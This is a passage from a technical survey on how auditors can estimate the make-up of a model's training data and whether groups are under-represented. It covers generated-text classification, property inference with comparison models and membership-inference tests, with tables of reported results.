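| Web pages | 81.10 | 83.99 | 76.88 | 75.37 |
| GitHub | 13.40 | 12.89 | 7.06 | 12.38 |
| Wikipedia | 0.10 | 2.04 | 0.04 | 8.31 |
| Books | 0.20 | 0.91 | 12.60 | 3.44 |
| ArXiv | 2.30 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.90 | 0.08 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Overlap | | 94.46 | | 86.41 |

For OLMo-1B, the method overestimates Wikipedia's share twentyfold and underestimates ArXiv's by a factor of about 26, so Wikipedia appears far more common than ArXiv when it is actually less common. For OLMo-3, it puts books at little more than a quarter of their documented share and Wikipedia at about 200 times its documented share. Some of the OLMo-3 errors could come from how Luo and colleagues sorted its sources into six categories. Using LLaMA's published mixture as the estimate for OLMo-3 would have scored 89.2%, nearly three points more than the method.

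These failures barely affect the overlap because it measures errors in percentage points, so missing a category completely lowers it by only that category's share. An auditor who reported that OLMo-1B's data contained no Wikipedia, books, ArXiv or Stack Exchange text, and added their combined 5.5% to the web's share, would score 94.5%, the same as the method.

Suppose the reference share for a group were 2%. A true share of 0.10% would give a representation ratio of 0.05, which is severe under-representation. But an auditor who estimated the share at 2.04% would calculate a ratio of 1.02 and report no gap.

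Such errors are more common when there are more categories. For Pythia-12B, the method estimates that US court opinions make up 0.84% of the data and summaries of medical research grants 7.54%, but the true shares are 7.09% and 0.35%. For StarCoder, it estimates zero for Java and JavaScript, which make up 13.0% and 9.7% of the data, and 27% for Python, which makes up 9%. The average error for StarCoder, 1.8 percentage points, is larger than the average share of its 87 languages, 1.1%, though Luo and colleagues consider the error low and take it as a sign that the method still filters out irrelevant languages.

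No standard adjustment would correct the estimates, because the size of the error varies between models. ArXiv's share is underestimated by a factor of 26 for OLMo-1B, 36 for LLaMA-7B and three for Amber.

Estimated differences between closely related models may be more reliable than the estimated shares themselves. Luo and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a small model's training text with text from a collection used to test for toxic language. The method's estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, all two to three points too high but in the right order. Luo and colleagues report no result for a model trained without any of this text, so an estimate of 2% or 3% might mean there was none. An auditor could perhaps use the method to see whether a developer had greatly increased a category between two versions of a model.

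None of these tests estimated the shares of natural languages. Classification errors might be smaller for languages, because software can recognise Georgian more easily than it can tell a blog from an encyclopaedia entry. But nobody has shown that models generate rare languages in proportion to their share of the data, and cleaning the output could add a bias. Liu and colleagues excluded incoherent text when calculating shares. Models write worse in languages with little training data, so this rule would probably discard more text in the languages an auditor is looking for.

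The representation of groups of people is even harder to estimate. An auditor can count generated texts that are about women or in a dialect, but can't count texts by women, because generated text has no author.

### Inverting data mixing laws

Correcting the classifier leaves open how the generated mixture relates to the training mixture. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, propose a way to calculate one from the other. They start from a data mixing law, a formula that developers use to predict how a mixture will affect a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For category i, the law is

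lossᵢ ≈ cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁α₁ + … + tᵢₙαₙ)

where α₁ to αₙ are the training shares and c, k and t are constants. The constant tᵢⱼ describes how training on category j affects predictions in category i. Liang and colleagues then assume that a category's share of the generated text, γᵢ, is exp(−lossᵢ), so that a model generates more of what it predicts well. Substituting this into the law and taking logarithms twice gives

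tᵢ₁α₁ + … + tᵢₙαₙ = log(−(log γᵢ + cᵢ) ÷ kᵢ)

Each category has one such equation. An auditor who knows the constants and has measured the generated shares could solve this system of linear equations for the training shares.

The assumption about γ is doubtful. If a model had only two categories of data and a loss of 2 in each, the formula would give each a share of exp(−2), or 13.5%, and the shares would add up to 27% instead of 100%. The derivation treats the average probability of a single text from a category as if it were the probability of generating any text from that category. The second probability also depends on how many different texts the category contains.

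Liang and colleagues could not run the calculation because nobody had published the constants for a large language model, and finding them requires training many models on different mixtures. They used the raw generated shares instead. They generated 100,000 texts from MAP-NEO 7B, an open model with a documented mixture, and classified them with more than 90% accuracy. The generated shares matched the documented ones for the two large categories, Common Crawl and code, but not for the others. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers choose mixtures, describes this method and the tokenizer method as promising but still significantly limited in accuracy and practical use.

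### Choosing categories and prompts

All the classification methods need a fixed list of categories. As with tokenizers, text from a category missing from the list counts toward the others, so an auditor can miss a whole category with no sign of the error in the estimates.

The categories must also be distinct. When Luo and colleagues treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate categories, the overlap fell from 95.1% to 42.4% for LLaMA-7B and from 94.5% to 19.5% for OLMo-1B. C4 is filtered Common Crawl text, so their rows in the confusion matrix are almost the same, and very different splits between them fit the observed shares about equally well.

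Mansour and Heckel had much less trouble separating these two sources, probably because their classifier was trained on the same processed text as the models. Such classifiers pick up traces of the processing as well as the subject matter. Theirs distinguished C4 from FineWeb with 87% accuracy, but only 72% after they removed line breaks, lists and other formatting. The label shift assumption may therefore not hold for secret data. If a developer cleaned web pages differently from how the auditor's reference collection was cleaned, the classifier could label the same pages differently.

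Prompts can change the estimate even more. Luo and colleagues compared six styles, of which the table shows four.

| Prompt style | OLMo-1B | LLaMA-7B | Amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 94.5% | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Conversational | 85.2% | 85.7% | 92.4% |
| Expository | 22.7% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| Coding | 22.7% | 66.7% | 36.8% |

The paper recommends neutral prompts because they work best for most of the general-purpose models. But conversational prompts would have raised Amber's score by more than 13 points, and only someone who already knew Amber's mixture could have discovered that. An auditor of a secret model can try several styles and see whether the estimates agree. If they differ widely, the method is unreliable for this model, and the auditor still doesn't know which estimate to trust.

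### Models trained to be assistants

Most people use models that were trained further after pretraining to follow instructions and hold conversations. Huang, Yadav and colleagues show in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) that this training can move a model's output away from the composition of its data, whether or not the developer intends it. Luo and colleagues warn that their central assumption may fail for such models, and their benchmark includes no chatbots.

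Obtaining a sample is difficult. Mansour and Heckel found that chat models such as GPT-4o respond to a single token by offering help, so they abandoned random generation for these models. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, avoided this problem by leaving out the chat template, the formatting that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. They gave 16 open models short prompts with no subject, such as "Actually,", and collected 256,000 texts. With the template, the same kind of prompt often led a model to ask what the user wanted to discuss.

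The models' output differed greatly by developer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Religion accounted for 4.6% of the texts from DeepSeek's models, 2.6% from Qwen, 1.9% from Llama and less than 0.05% from GPT-OSS. The share for DeepSeek was at least 90 times that for GPT-OSS, which could mean that DeepSeek's training data had a correspondingly larger share of religious text. Later training on mathematics and programming could also have crowded out other subjects, and the generated text alone cannot separate the two explanations.

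Kwon and Zou report that GPT-OSS, when unprompted, wrote about law in less than 0.2% of texts, the lowest rate of the four model families, yet it does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests. It presumably still learned from a good deal of legal text. So a subject's absence from unprompted text is only weak evidence that the training data lacks it.

Kwon and Zou chose models they could run themselves because a company's online service may add hidden instructions or alter the output. An auditor with only black-box access to a commercial chatbot usually cannot remove the chat template or rule out such changes. The mix of topics in the chatbot's text therefore describes the product's behaviour, and nobody has yet shown how to infer the pretraining data from it.

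## Estimating a group's share with comparison models

An auditor can train comparison models on data of known composition and check which of them behave most like the audited model.

This technique, called property inference, began as an attack on privacy. In 2013, Ateniese and colleagues trained models on datasets with and without a certain property, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of model. They used the classifier to infer facts such as the accents in a speech recogniser's training data. Ganju and colleagues adapted the attack to neural networks in 2018. In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), Suri and Evans gave the attack a general definition and tested it under stricter conditions.

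The attacks by Ateniese and Ganju relied on the model's weights, which companies usually keep secret when they sell a model as a service. Juarez and colleagues' audit needs only grey-box access, and they suggest looking for the learning algorithm and training set size in patents, white papers and the company's documentation.

### How the group-shift audit works

The audit tests one hypothesis: that the developer drew the training data from the reference distribution. It suits models that make a single prediction about a person, such as whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Suppose the reference is an equal number of men and women. The auditor then takes four steps:

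1. Train a comparison model on balanced data, using the developer's learning algorithm.
2. Query the audited model and the comparison model in batches, and record each model's accuracy on each batch. Train a simple classifier to guess, from the accuracy alone, which of the two models produced a batch of answers.
3. Measure how often the classifier guesses correctly on batches of men and on batches of women. The difference is the audit score.
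4. Repeat the whole procedure many times with a stand-in for the audited model, also trained on balanced data. Any difference between men and women in these control runs is due to chance. If the real model's score is higher than 90% of the control scores, conclude that the data under-represents women.

The threshold in the last step allows a false alarm for one balanced model in ten. An auditor who thinks a false accusation is worse than a missed case could set it higher.

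The third step relies on overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on cases that closely resemble its training examples. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time about people who have a close match in the training data and 70% of the time about everyone else. If the training data is balanced and 60% of each sex has a close match, accuracy is 82% for both men and women. If the developer trains mostly on men, 75% of men and 45% of women might have a close match. Accuracy would then be 85% for men and 79% for women, but the average would still be 82%.

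A classifier given only the average could not tell these two models apart. If it has learned to associate high accuracy with the audited model, it will be right more than half the time for men and less than half the time for women, and the audit tests for that difference.

### Results by task

Juarez and colleagues tested the audit on four datasets. They compared it with an accuracy-gap test, which labels a group under-represented if the model is less accurate for that group. The reference was always an even split between two groups.

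The main measure in the results is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen model trained on skewed data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen model trained on balanced data. An AUC of 100% means the scores separate the two kinds of model perfectly, and 50% is no better than chance. The last column of the table gives the audit's detection rate, the proportion of skewed models it catches at a false alarm rate of 10%.

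| Task and over-represented group | Group's share of the data | Audit AUC | Accuracy-gap AUC | Audit detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from faces (UTKFace), White people | 100% | 79.7% | 99.6% | 64% |
| Gender from faces (CelebA), young people | 100% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Dose of the drug warfarin, White patients | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 90% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 82% |
| | 80% | 62.9% | 40.8% | 38% |
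| | 60% | 49.4% | 5.0% | 12% |
| Income, men | 100% | 99.2% | 61.0% | 98% |
| | 90% | 90.4% | 10.6% | 80% |
| | 80% | 70.8% | 0.2% | 41% |
| | 60% | 50.5% | 0% | 15% |

The audit can detect severe under-representation but not moderate cases. When men make up 90% of the income data, women's representation ratio is 0.2 (10% ÷ 50%) and the audit catches 80% of the models. At a ratio of 0.4 it catches 41%. At 0.8, the threshold used for drug trials, it catches 15%, barely more than the false alarm rate.

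The simple accuracy-gap test works better on the UTKFace images than on the income data. A model trained only on White faces was correct for 85.0% of White people and 79.1% of others, so accuracy was higher for the over-represented group, as the test assumes. In the income data, the gap was usually misleading because women's incomes were easier to predict. A model trained on data that was 90% men was still more accurate for women (79.8%) than for men (78.5%), so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have concluded that men were under-represented.

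The near-zero accuracy-gap scores also show that this was a weak version of the test. With 60% men, the data is almost balanced, so a test that compared the model's gap with the gap in balanced models should score near 50%, but the reported score is 0%. For income, the scores closely match the probability that the model is more accurate for men than for women, which doesn't depend on how a balanced model would behave.

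A fairer simple test would measure the change in the gap between women and men. The model's advantage for women was 4.3 percentage points when men made up 60% of the income data and 1.3 points when they made up 90%. An auditor with balanced comparison models could detect such a change by subtraction, without training a classifier. Juarez and colleagues do not report results for this test. Their experiments therefore give good reason to use comparison models, but not to train a classifier to tell them apart.

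They also checked whether other changes in the data would cause false alarms. They kept equal numbers of young and old faces but drew them from two collections instead of one, and the audit flagged only 8% of the models. This is encouraging, but the change affected both age groups, whereas in the earlier example of a lender whose data leaves out poor neighbourhoods, minority applicants' records would change more than other applicants' records. The audit might then detect a difference between the groups without showing how much of it came from the minority's smaller share.

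Even when a finding is correct, the auditor learns only that the data probably departs from the reference, and probably by a large amount. The finding does not include an estimate of the group's share. It can still be useful, because a developer can dismiss an accuracy gap by saying that one group is harder to predict, but evidence of a skewed training set points to something the developer could fix.

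### How often a positive finding is right

The detection rate is the probability that the auditor flags a model whose data is skewed. Someone reading the audit wants to know the reverse, the probability that the data is skewed given that the auditor has flagged the model. Juarez and colleagues leave this question open, because the answer depends on how common under-representation is among commercial models. If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and p the proportion of all models with skewed data, then

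probability that a positive finding is right = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose an audit has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and 20% of models have skewed data. Out of 100 models, the auditor flags 16 of the 20 with skewed data and 8 of the 80 with balanced data. Of the 24 flagged models, 16, or two in three, have skewed data.

If only 5% of models had skewed data, 30% of positive findings would be correct, and if half of them did, 89% would be. A negative finding is more informative in this example. The auditor clears 76 models, only four of which have skewed data, so the probability of skewed data falls from 20% to about 5%.

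These figures assume a severe imbalance. For income data with 80% men, where the detection rate is 41%, about half of the positive findings would be wrong. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since the auditor estimates it from a limited number of control runs. Juarez and colleagues used 50 runs for the faces and the drug doses, so an estimated rate of 10% has a standard error of about four percentage points. If the real rate were 14%, the proportion of correct findings in the main example would fall from 67% to 59%.

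Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests at a 10% false alarm rate, a perfectly balanced model has a 65% chance of producing at least one. Repeating the audit on the same model only partly helps, because any chance effects of that model's training will affect every repetition. An auditor should therefore treat a positive finding as a reason to ask for the data, unless other evidence already makes under-representation likely.

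### How much a model reveals about its data

Experiments can easily exaggerate how well property inference works. Ganju and colleagues trained models on census records in which either 38% or 65% of the people were women, and could tell the two kinds of model apart with 97% accuracy. Suri and Evans reproduced this result with the original design, in which the attacker's records overlapped with the developer's and the two datasets could differ in size and in their proportion of high earners. When they removed the overlap and these differences, accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

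In the more careful test, a simpler method worked as well as Ganju's classifier (63%). The classifier used the weights of 800 comparison models for each mixture. Suri and Evans trained 50 for each and chose the accuracy threshold that best separated the models by mixture.

They also express their results as the number of training records that would be equally informative. Rearranging the standard-error formula for samples of open corpora shows that, for a true share of p, an estimate with a typical error of e is worth

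n = p(1 − p) ÷ e²

If women make up 50% of a model's training data and the estimate is typically off by 16 percentage points, the estimate is about as accurate as one from a random sample of ten training records (0.25 ÷ 0.0256). Suri and Evans trained classifiers to estimate the share of women directly, and their estimates for census data were about as accurate as a sample of nine records. Hand X-rays were an exception, at 269 records, perhaps because girls' and boys' bones mature at different ages. Most attempts to tell which of two mixtures a model was trained on were equivalent to sampling fewer than two records.

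The estimates for census data required the model's weights and hundreds of comparison models. An auditor would usually have learned more about a group's share from a dozen randomly chosen training records.

### Language models fine-tuned on medical dialogues

Language models might reveal more about their training data than models that output a single prediction, because they produce text. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* with a benchmark called PropInfer. They took patient-doctor conversations from a public dataset and used GPT-4o to label each patient as male or female. They fine-tuned three open models on sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, with three models for each share.

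Each model was fine-tuned in two ways. In the first, the model learned to predict the whole dialogue, including the patient's description of the problem. In the second, it received the patient's words as input but learned to predict only the doctor's answer. Companies use both methods, and an outsider may not know which one a company chose.

Huang and colleagues then estimated the share of women in two ways:

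- Generated text. They gave the model the opening of a patient's message, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and let it continue. They collected 2,000 texts for each of three openings and counted how many of the imaginary patients were women. This requires only black-box access.
- Comparison models. They fine-tuned at least 35 models on other conversations from the same source, with shares of women from 20% to 80%. They measured how often certain words appeared in each model's output, and trained a further model to predict the share of women from these frequencies. This requires grey-box access, since the auditor must know the original model, the fine-tuning method and the size of the dataset.

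The table gives the average error for Llama-3, in percentage points. The last row shows the error of an auditor who ignores the model and always answers 50%.

| What the model learned | Method | 30% women | 50% women | 70% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogues | Generated text | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Whole dialogues | Comparison models | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Answers only | Generated text | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
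| Answers only | Comparison models | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| Either | Always answering 50% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Generated text gives an accurate estimate of the share of women among patients when the model was trained on whole dialogues. Patients usually reveal their gender in their messages, so a model that learns to write such messages also learns how often the writers are women. With about 500 generated texts, the average error for Llama-3 fell below two percentage points.

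Training a model only on the answers does little to change how it writes patients' messages, so the patients it invents still largely reflect its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, 62.6% of the patients Llama-3 invented were women. The errors in the third row are consistent with a model that wrote about 55% women whether the fine-tuning data had 30%, 50% or 70%. Averaged over the three shares, these errors are slightly larger than those from always answering 50%.

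Comparison models help because they have the same distortion as the audited model. An auditor who knows how a model fine-tuned on 30% women behaves can recognise that behaviour even if the model doesn't write about women 30% of the time. Doctors' answers also contain some clues to the patient's gender. For the original Llama model, the most informative words included "ovaries" and "spotting". These words correlated less strongly with the share of women (about 0.8) than "his" and "female" did when the model had learned whole dialogues (over 0.95 in absolute value).

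With comparison models, the average error for Llama-3 was about 9 points, a modest improvement on the 13 points from always answering 50%. For Pythia, another of the three models, comparison models were no better than that guess. Some of the words chosen for Llama-3, such as "yielding" and "particular", have no obvious connection with gender. They may reflect the specific patients in the auditor's conversations, and in a real audit those patients would resemble the hospital's less closely.

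The method also depends on knowing the original model. Huang and colleagues used comparison models built from Llama-3 to study a fine-tuned Llama-1. For answers only, the error rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20 when the true share of women was 30% or 70%, the same error as always answering 50%. For whole dialogues, the mismatch had little effect on the error.

Smaller categories were harder to estimate, even in favourable conditions. In another dataset, 10.6% of conversations concerned pregnancy and childbirth. A Llama-3 model fine-tuned on whole dialogues gave an average error of 4.6 percentage points, so the estimated share was probably only about 6%. If the reference share were also 10.6%, the true representation ratio would be 1, but this estimate would give about 0.57. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 had written about childbirth in 0.3% of its texts. Huang and colleagues suspect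 that safety training had discouraged the subject.

Generated text gives much better estimates here than it did for pretraining mixtures, but the task is also much easier. The auditor knows what kind of document the data contains and how it begins, the model was trained on a small dataset for five epochs, and the groups are large. An average error of one percentage point is excellent for a group with a 30% share, but it would make the estimate useless if the group's share were 0.1%.

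### Checking data that a customer has paid for

Some companies order a model trained on data collected to their requirements but never receive the data. *Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS* (Xu, Xu and Chen, 2023) proposes a way to check whether the supplier met those requirements (MLaaS stands for "machine learning as a service"). For example, a shopping website might want a model trained on reviews of shops throughout a city, and the supplier might save money by collecting reviews from a single district.

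An independent inspector looks for "data origins", the people, places or things that the records come from or describe, rather than individual records. In the example, each shop is an origin. The inspector collects a few reviews of each shop, which need not be the ones the supplier used, and trains a comparison model on reviews of only some of the shops. The inspector then trains a classifier to distinguish a model's responses for shops in its training data from its responses for other shops, and applies the classifier to the supplied model.

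In principle, this could measure representation. An inspector could take a list of newspapers from every region of a country and estimate what proportion of each region's newspapers the developer had used. The result would be a share of newspapers, not of text, and the inspector would have to correct it for the classifier's errors.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, treating each film as an origin. The classifier correctly identified whether a film was in the training data up to 87% of the time in a test with 102 films, and up to 83% with 374. These results required access to the model's internal layers. With only the final output, accuracy was 70% with 102 films and 78% with 374, compared with 50% for guessing.

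The paper also claims up to 99.3% confidence in estimating the diversity and fairness of the secret data, which overstates the evidence. "Fairness" here compares how positive reviews are when they mention women and when they do not, so it does not measure women's share of the data. The 99.3% is a p-value of 0.993 from a test for differences between the estimated and true distributions. A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. Random guessing scored 0.659 on the same test, so the test found no clear difference between guesses and the true distribution either.

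The larger test, with 374 films, gives a more useful comparison. Random guessing produced a clearly wrong distribution of the fairness measure, while most of the inspector's estimates did not. But the inspector's diversity estimates differed significantly from the true values at every layer of the model.

The method also assumes that the inspector can draw a random sample of origins from the whole population of data. Xu (2023), in a summary also called *Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS*, acknowledges that this is a demanding requirement and may be hard to meet in practice. If a customer has a list of particular shops, the inspector only has to check those shops, which is much less demanding. The method is therefore better suited to enforcing a contract than to measuring how well a dataset represents a population.

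### Whether the approach can reach frontier models

Each of PropInfer's comparison models took only 1.5 to 3 hours to fine-tune on two graphics processors, so 35 of them took between about 100 and 200 processor-hours. Applying the same method to a leading model's pretraining data would mean pretraining dozens of models of similar size. Even at 1,000 tokens each, 6,500 medical dialogues would contain only 6.5 million tokens. OpenAI's and Anthropic's corpora, at more than 10 trillion tokens each, are over a million times as large. Auditors have the resources to train comparison tokenizers, but not comparison models on this scale.

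An auditor could train much smaller comparison models, but none of these experiments shows that the same patterns would appear in the large one. The failed attempt to study Llama-1 with Llama-3 gives reason for doubt. Both models come from the same company and have about eight billion parameters or fewer, yet changing the base model was enough to make the estimates for answers-only training worthless.

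Differences in training method can matter as much as differences in the data. Juarez and colleagues trained models on the incomes of Californian men from a 2018 survey, using an algorithm that combines many decision trees, and found an accuracy gap of 0.3 percentage points between men and women. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, also used the incomes of Californian men from that survey, but prepared the data differently and trained a small neural network. The gap was 14.3 points. An auditor comparing a model from each study would see a large difference, even though both were trained only on men's data.

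Later training can also hide the original imbalance. Naidu fine-tuned the model on women's records, mixed with some of the men's, and penalised unequal error rates. The accuracy gap fell from 14.3 points to 2.5. Naidu proposes this as a way to keep the composition of data confidential, but a developer who only wanted a fairer model might do the same. An auditor could then infer little about the original dataset from the accuracy gap. Naidu did not test whether comparison models could still detect the imbalance.

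Huang and colleagues found in their 2026 follow-up to PropInfer that further training of a language model can distort estimates made with comparison models, as well as the text the model generates. They acknowledge that someone could use this to obscure demographic bias in the training data. An auditor could try to give the comparison models the same further training, but would need to know what it involved, and developers of leading models publish few of the details.

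Pretraining may also leave a weaker trace than fine-tuning. The group-shift audit depends on overfitting, and the PropInfer models saw each dialogue five times. A developer with trillions of tokens has less reason to repeat most of them, so the model may learn less from any one document. Developers do sometimes repeat scarce text, however, including text in small languages. Nobody has tested whether comparison models can measure shares as small as those languages have. Those in PropInfer covered shares from 20% to 80%.

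Comparison models are more practical for smaller systems that make decisions about people, such as loan-scoring models, if the auditor can find out the learning algorithm and obtain similar records. They could also help with a medical chatbot fine-tuned from a known open-weight model. The auditor would learn something about the patients in the fine-tuning data, but nothing about who was missing from the pretraining corpus.

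## Testing what a model recognises and how well it serves each group

Few auditors could afford to train comparison models for a leading language model, but they can test the finished model with material they already hold. An auditor with an archive of Welsh newspapers can look for signs that the model was trained on the articles, and one with matching questions in Welsh and English can check whether the model answers both equally well. The auditor would need further assumptions to estimate from either result how much of the training data is Welsh.

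### How a membership test works

A language model gives every token a probability based on the text before it. Its loss on a passage is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens. If the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the loss is 1.04. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the simplest membership test treats a low loss as a sign that a passage was in the training data.

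A cliché can have a low loss even if the passage containing it is new to the model, so most tests try to correct for predictability. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes several corrections. One subtracts a second model's loss, another divides the loss by the passage's compressed size, and a third averages the loss over only the least likely tokens. All of them require token probabilities, which most commercial services withhold.

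Researchers tried the tests on Pythia models, whose training data and held-out test data are both public. For the largest model, the plain loss test had an AUC of 51.3% across the whole dataset, where chance is 50%, and the best corrected test reached 55.8%. Computer code was the main exception, with an AUC of up to 69%.

One reason for the poor results is that developers train models on most pretraining text only about once. When Duan and colleagues tested models trained on the same text several times, the tests worked better with each additional pass. Another reason is that "unseen" text usually overlaps with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

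Earlier studies had reported AUCs of up to 80% for telling whether a model had seen a text in training, but most took their "seen" text from before the model's cutoff date and their "unseen" text from after it. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that used only word counts and no language model. On six datasets split by date, it often beat the published tests, so those tests could have been detecting new vocabulary. An auditor who compares one community's old novels with another's recent journalism could likewise mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in what the model was trained on.

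Newer tests have not solved the problem. Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, but the AUC stayed below 70% in practical settings. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 tests on the open OLMo 2 models in *OLMo-Detect*, using seen and unseen texts matched for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. Two tests tied for the best average AUC, 68%, and one of them was among the oldest and simplest.

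The type of text mattered more than the stage of training. The more effective tests averaged 86% on purpose-built mathematics problems and 59% on everything else. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts, AUCs moved by up to 42 points, in either direction. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised one test's score by 29 points and lowered another's by 31. An auditor therefore can't assume that poorly matched texts will bias the result in a known direction.

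### One document or a whole collection

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the most controlled experiment so far. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training with the same data in the same order, but inserted several thousand new documents. They chose each one by coin flip from a pair of documents with the same source and similar length and difficulty. The developer's original run showed how the model would have behaved without the insertions.

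With that run as the reference, inserting a document once had a clear effect on average, but individual documents could rarely be identified. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the standard comparison detected 3.8% of the inserted documents. If only 0.2% of the documents tested had been in the data, fewer than one in 100 flags would be correct.

Evidence about a collection is much stronger because the noise in individual documents averages out. For a test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the number of matched pairs is roughly

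n = (2.49 ÷ d)²

where d is the average difference between inserted documents and their partners, divided by its standard deviation. Here d was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough. A model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as good a reference, requiring 14 pairs. With the published model from before this stage of training, d fell to 0.27 and the number rose to 87. An outsider studying a proprietary model would usually have a worse reference than any of these.

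Testing more documents doesn't help if the comparison texts are unsuitable. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 scientific preprints with Stack Exchange posts, none of which the model had been trained on. The test wrongly flagged the preprints as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The documents inserted into the training data included many other preprints, which had made the model better at predicting preprints in general.

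This side effect reflects training on similar text, but it didn't rise steadily with the amount of that text, which limits its use for measuring representation. Edited Wikipedia pages made up more of the inserted tokens than ordinary Wikipedia pages, yet the model's predictions improved less on unseen edited pages than on unseen ordinary ones.

### Estimating how much of a collection a developer used

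An auditor may want to know what fraction of an archive went into the training data. Dataset usage inference estimates this fraction without deciding which individual documents the developer used. If π is the fraction used, the membership scores for the archive should be a mixture:

distribution for the archive = π × distribution for used items + (1 − π) × distribution for unused items

The calculation resembles the correction for classifier errors in open corpora. Suppose a test flags 56% of used documents and 44% of unused ones, which is about what an AUC of 58% allows. If it flags 50% of the archive, then π is (50 − 44) ÷ (56 − 44), or 50%. But if the archive's style makes the test flag three percentage points more of both the used and unused documents in it, the test will flag 53% of the archive and the auditor will estimate π at 75%. The error is this large because the test is weak,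 with only 12 points between its rates for used and unused documents.

Older methods needed comparison models and a set of items known to be absent from the training data. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, remove both requirements for image generators:

1. Use a different type of image generator to make an altered version of every image in the collection. These new images serve as the unused examples.
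2. Pass the original images through the same compression and reconstruction software, so that both sets contain similar artificial traces.
3. Run several membership tests on both sets.
4. Find the value of π that best explains the scores for the originals.

The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for collections of 1,000 images. The ranges cover four ways of doing the last step.

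| Audited model | With genuine unused images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RAR-XXL | 4.1–8.6 | 5.8–8.3 |
| RAR-XL | 4.5–11.0 | 8.1–10.8 |
| VAR-30 | 3.6–9.7 | 9.7–10.1 |
| VAR-24 | 8.0–17.4 | 11.2–12.6 |
| DiT-RF-XL (a diffusion model) | 6.5–9.5 | 21.9–27.9 |

The generated images are a reasonable substitute for genuine unused ones for the first four models, but not for the diffusion model. An auditor who always answered 50% would be off by about 25 points on average if the true fractions were evenly spread. The tests also left out collections that the developer had not used at all, so they don't show how often the method would falsely report some use.

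The method needs only about 42 minutes of processor time for RAR-XXL, compared with more than 1,500 hours to train one comparison model. But Łapacz and colleagues tested it only on image generators trained on about 1.3 million images, and these models had almost certainly seen each image many times. Pretraining text leaves a much fainter trace in a model, and nobody has shown that rewritten text could replace the generated images.

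If the method worked for text, an auditor could compare the shares of two archives that a developer used. Suppose the auditor estimated that the developer used 60% of a French newspaper archive and 20% of a Breton one. Breton's representation ratio relative to French, with the two archives as the reference, would be one third. If each estimate could be off by ten percentage points, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.6. The ratio would describe only what the developer took from the archives, not how much other French or Breton text the corpus contains.

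### Probing closed models with surprising words

When a service returns only text, an auditor can hide a word and ask the model to restore it. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to find the words in a passage that are hardest to guess from the context, then hide them one at a time. If the audited model restores at least two of them, they count the passage as memorised. For some kinds of text, they first discard any word that other small models can guess.

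Ravichander and colleagues tested the method on extracts from novels. Of the passages it flagged for GPT-4, 82–83% came from books they treated as memorised (its precision), and it caught 62–75% of the passages from those books (its recall). Asking GPT-4 to continue a passage was far less precise, at 57%. On 100 articles from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and 100 later articles from CNN, the method's precision fell to 65% and its recall to 44%.

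Those results may overstate how well the method detects training data. The "memorised" books were popular titles and the unseen ones came out in 2023, so the sets differed in fame and date. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that developers could train later models to resist such probes. The method works only when a text has left a strong imprint on the model. It detected only 7–30% of the famous passages with Llama 2 and 10–47% with GPT-3.5, so a model's failure to restore missing words is weak evidence that a text was absent from its training data.

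### Comparing two communities' literatures

An auditor could run such a probe on books by two communities and compare the results. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, ran a similar test on 571 works of English-language fiction. They took 100 short passages from each book, hid the only name in each passage and asked GPT-4 to supply it. Always guessing "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time.

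| Books | Names GPT-4 restored |
|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

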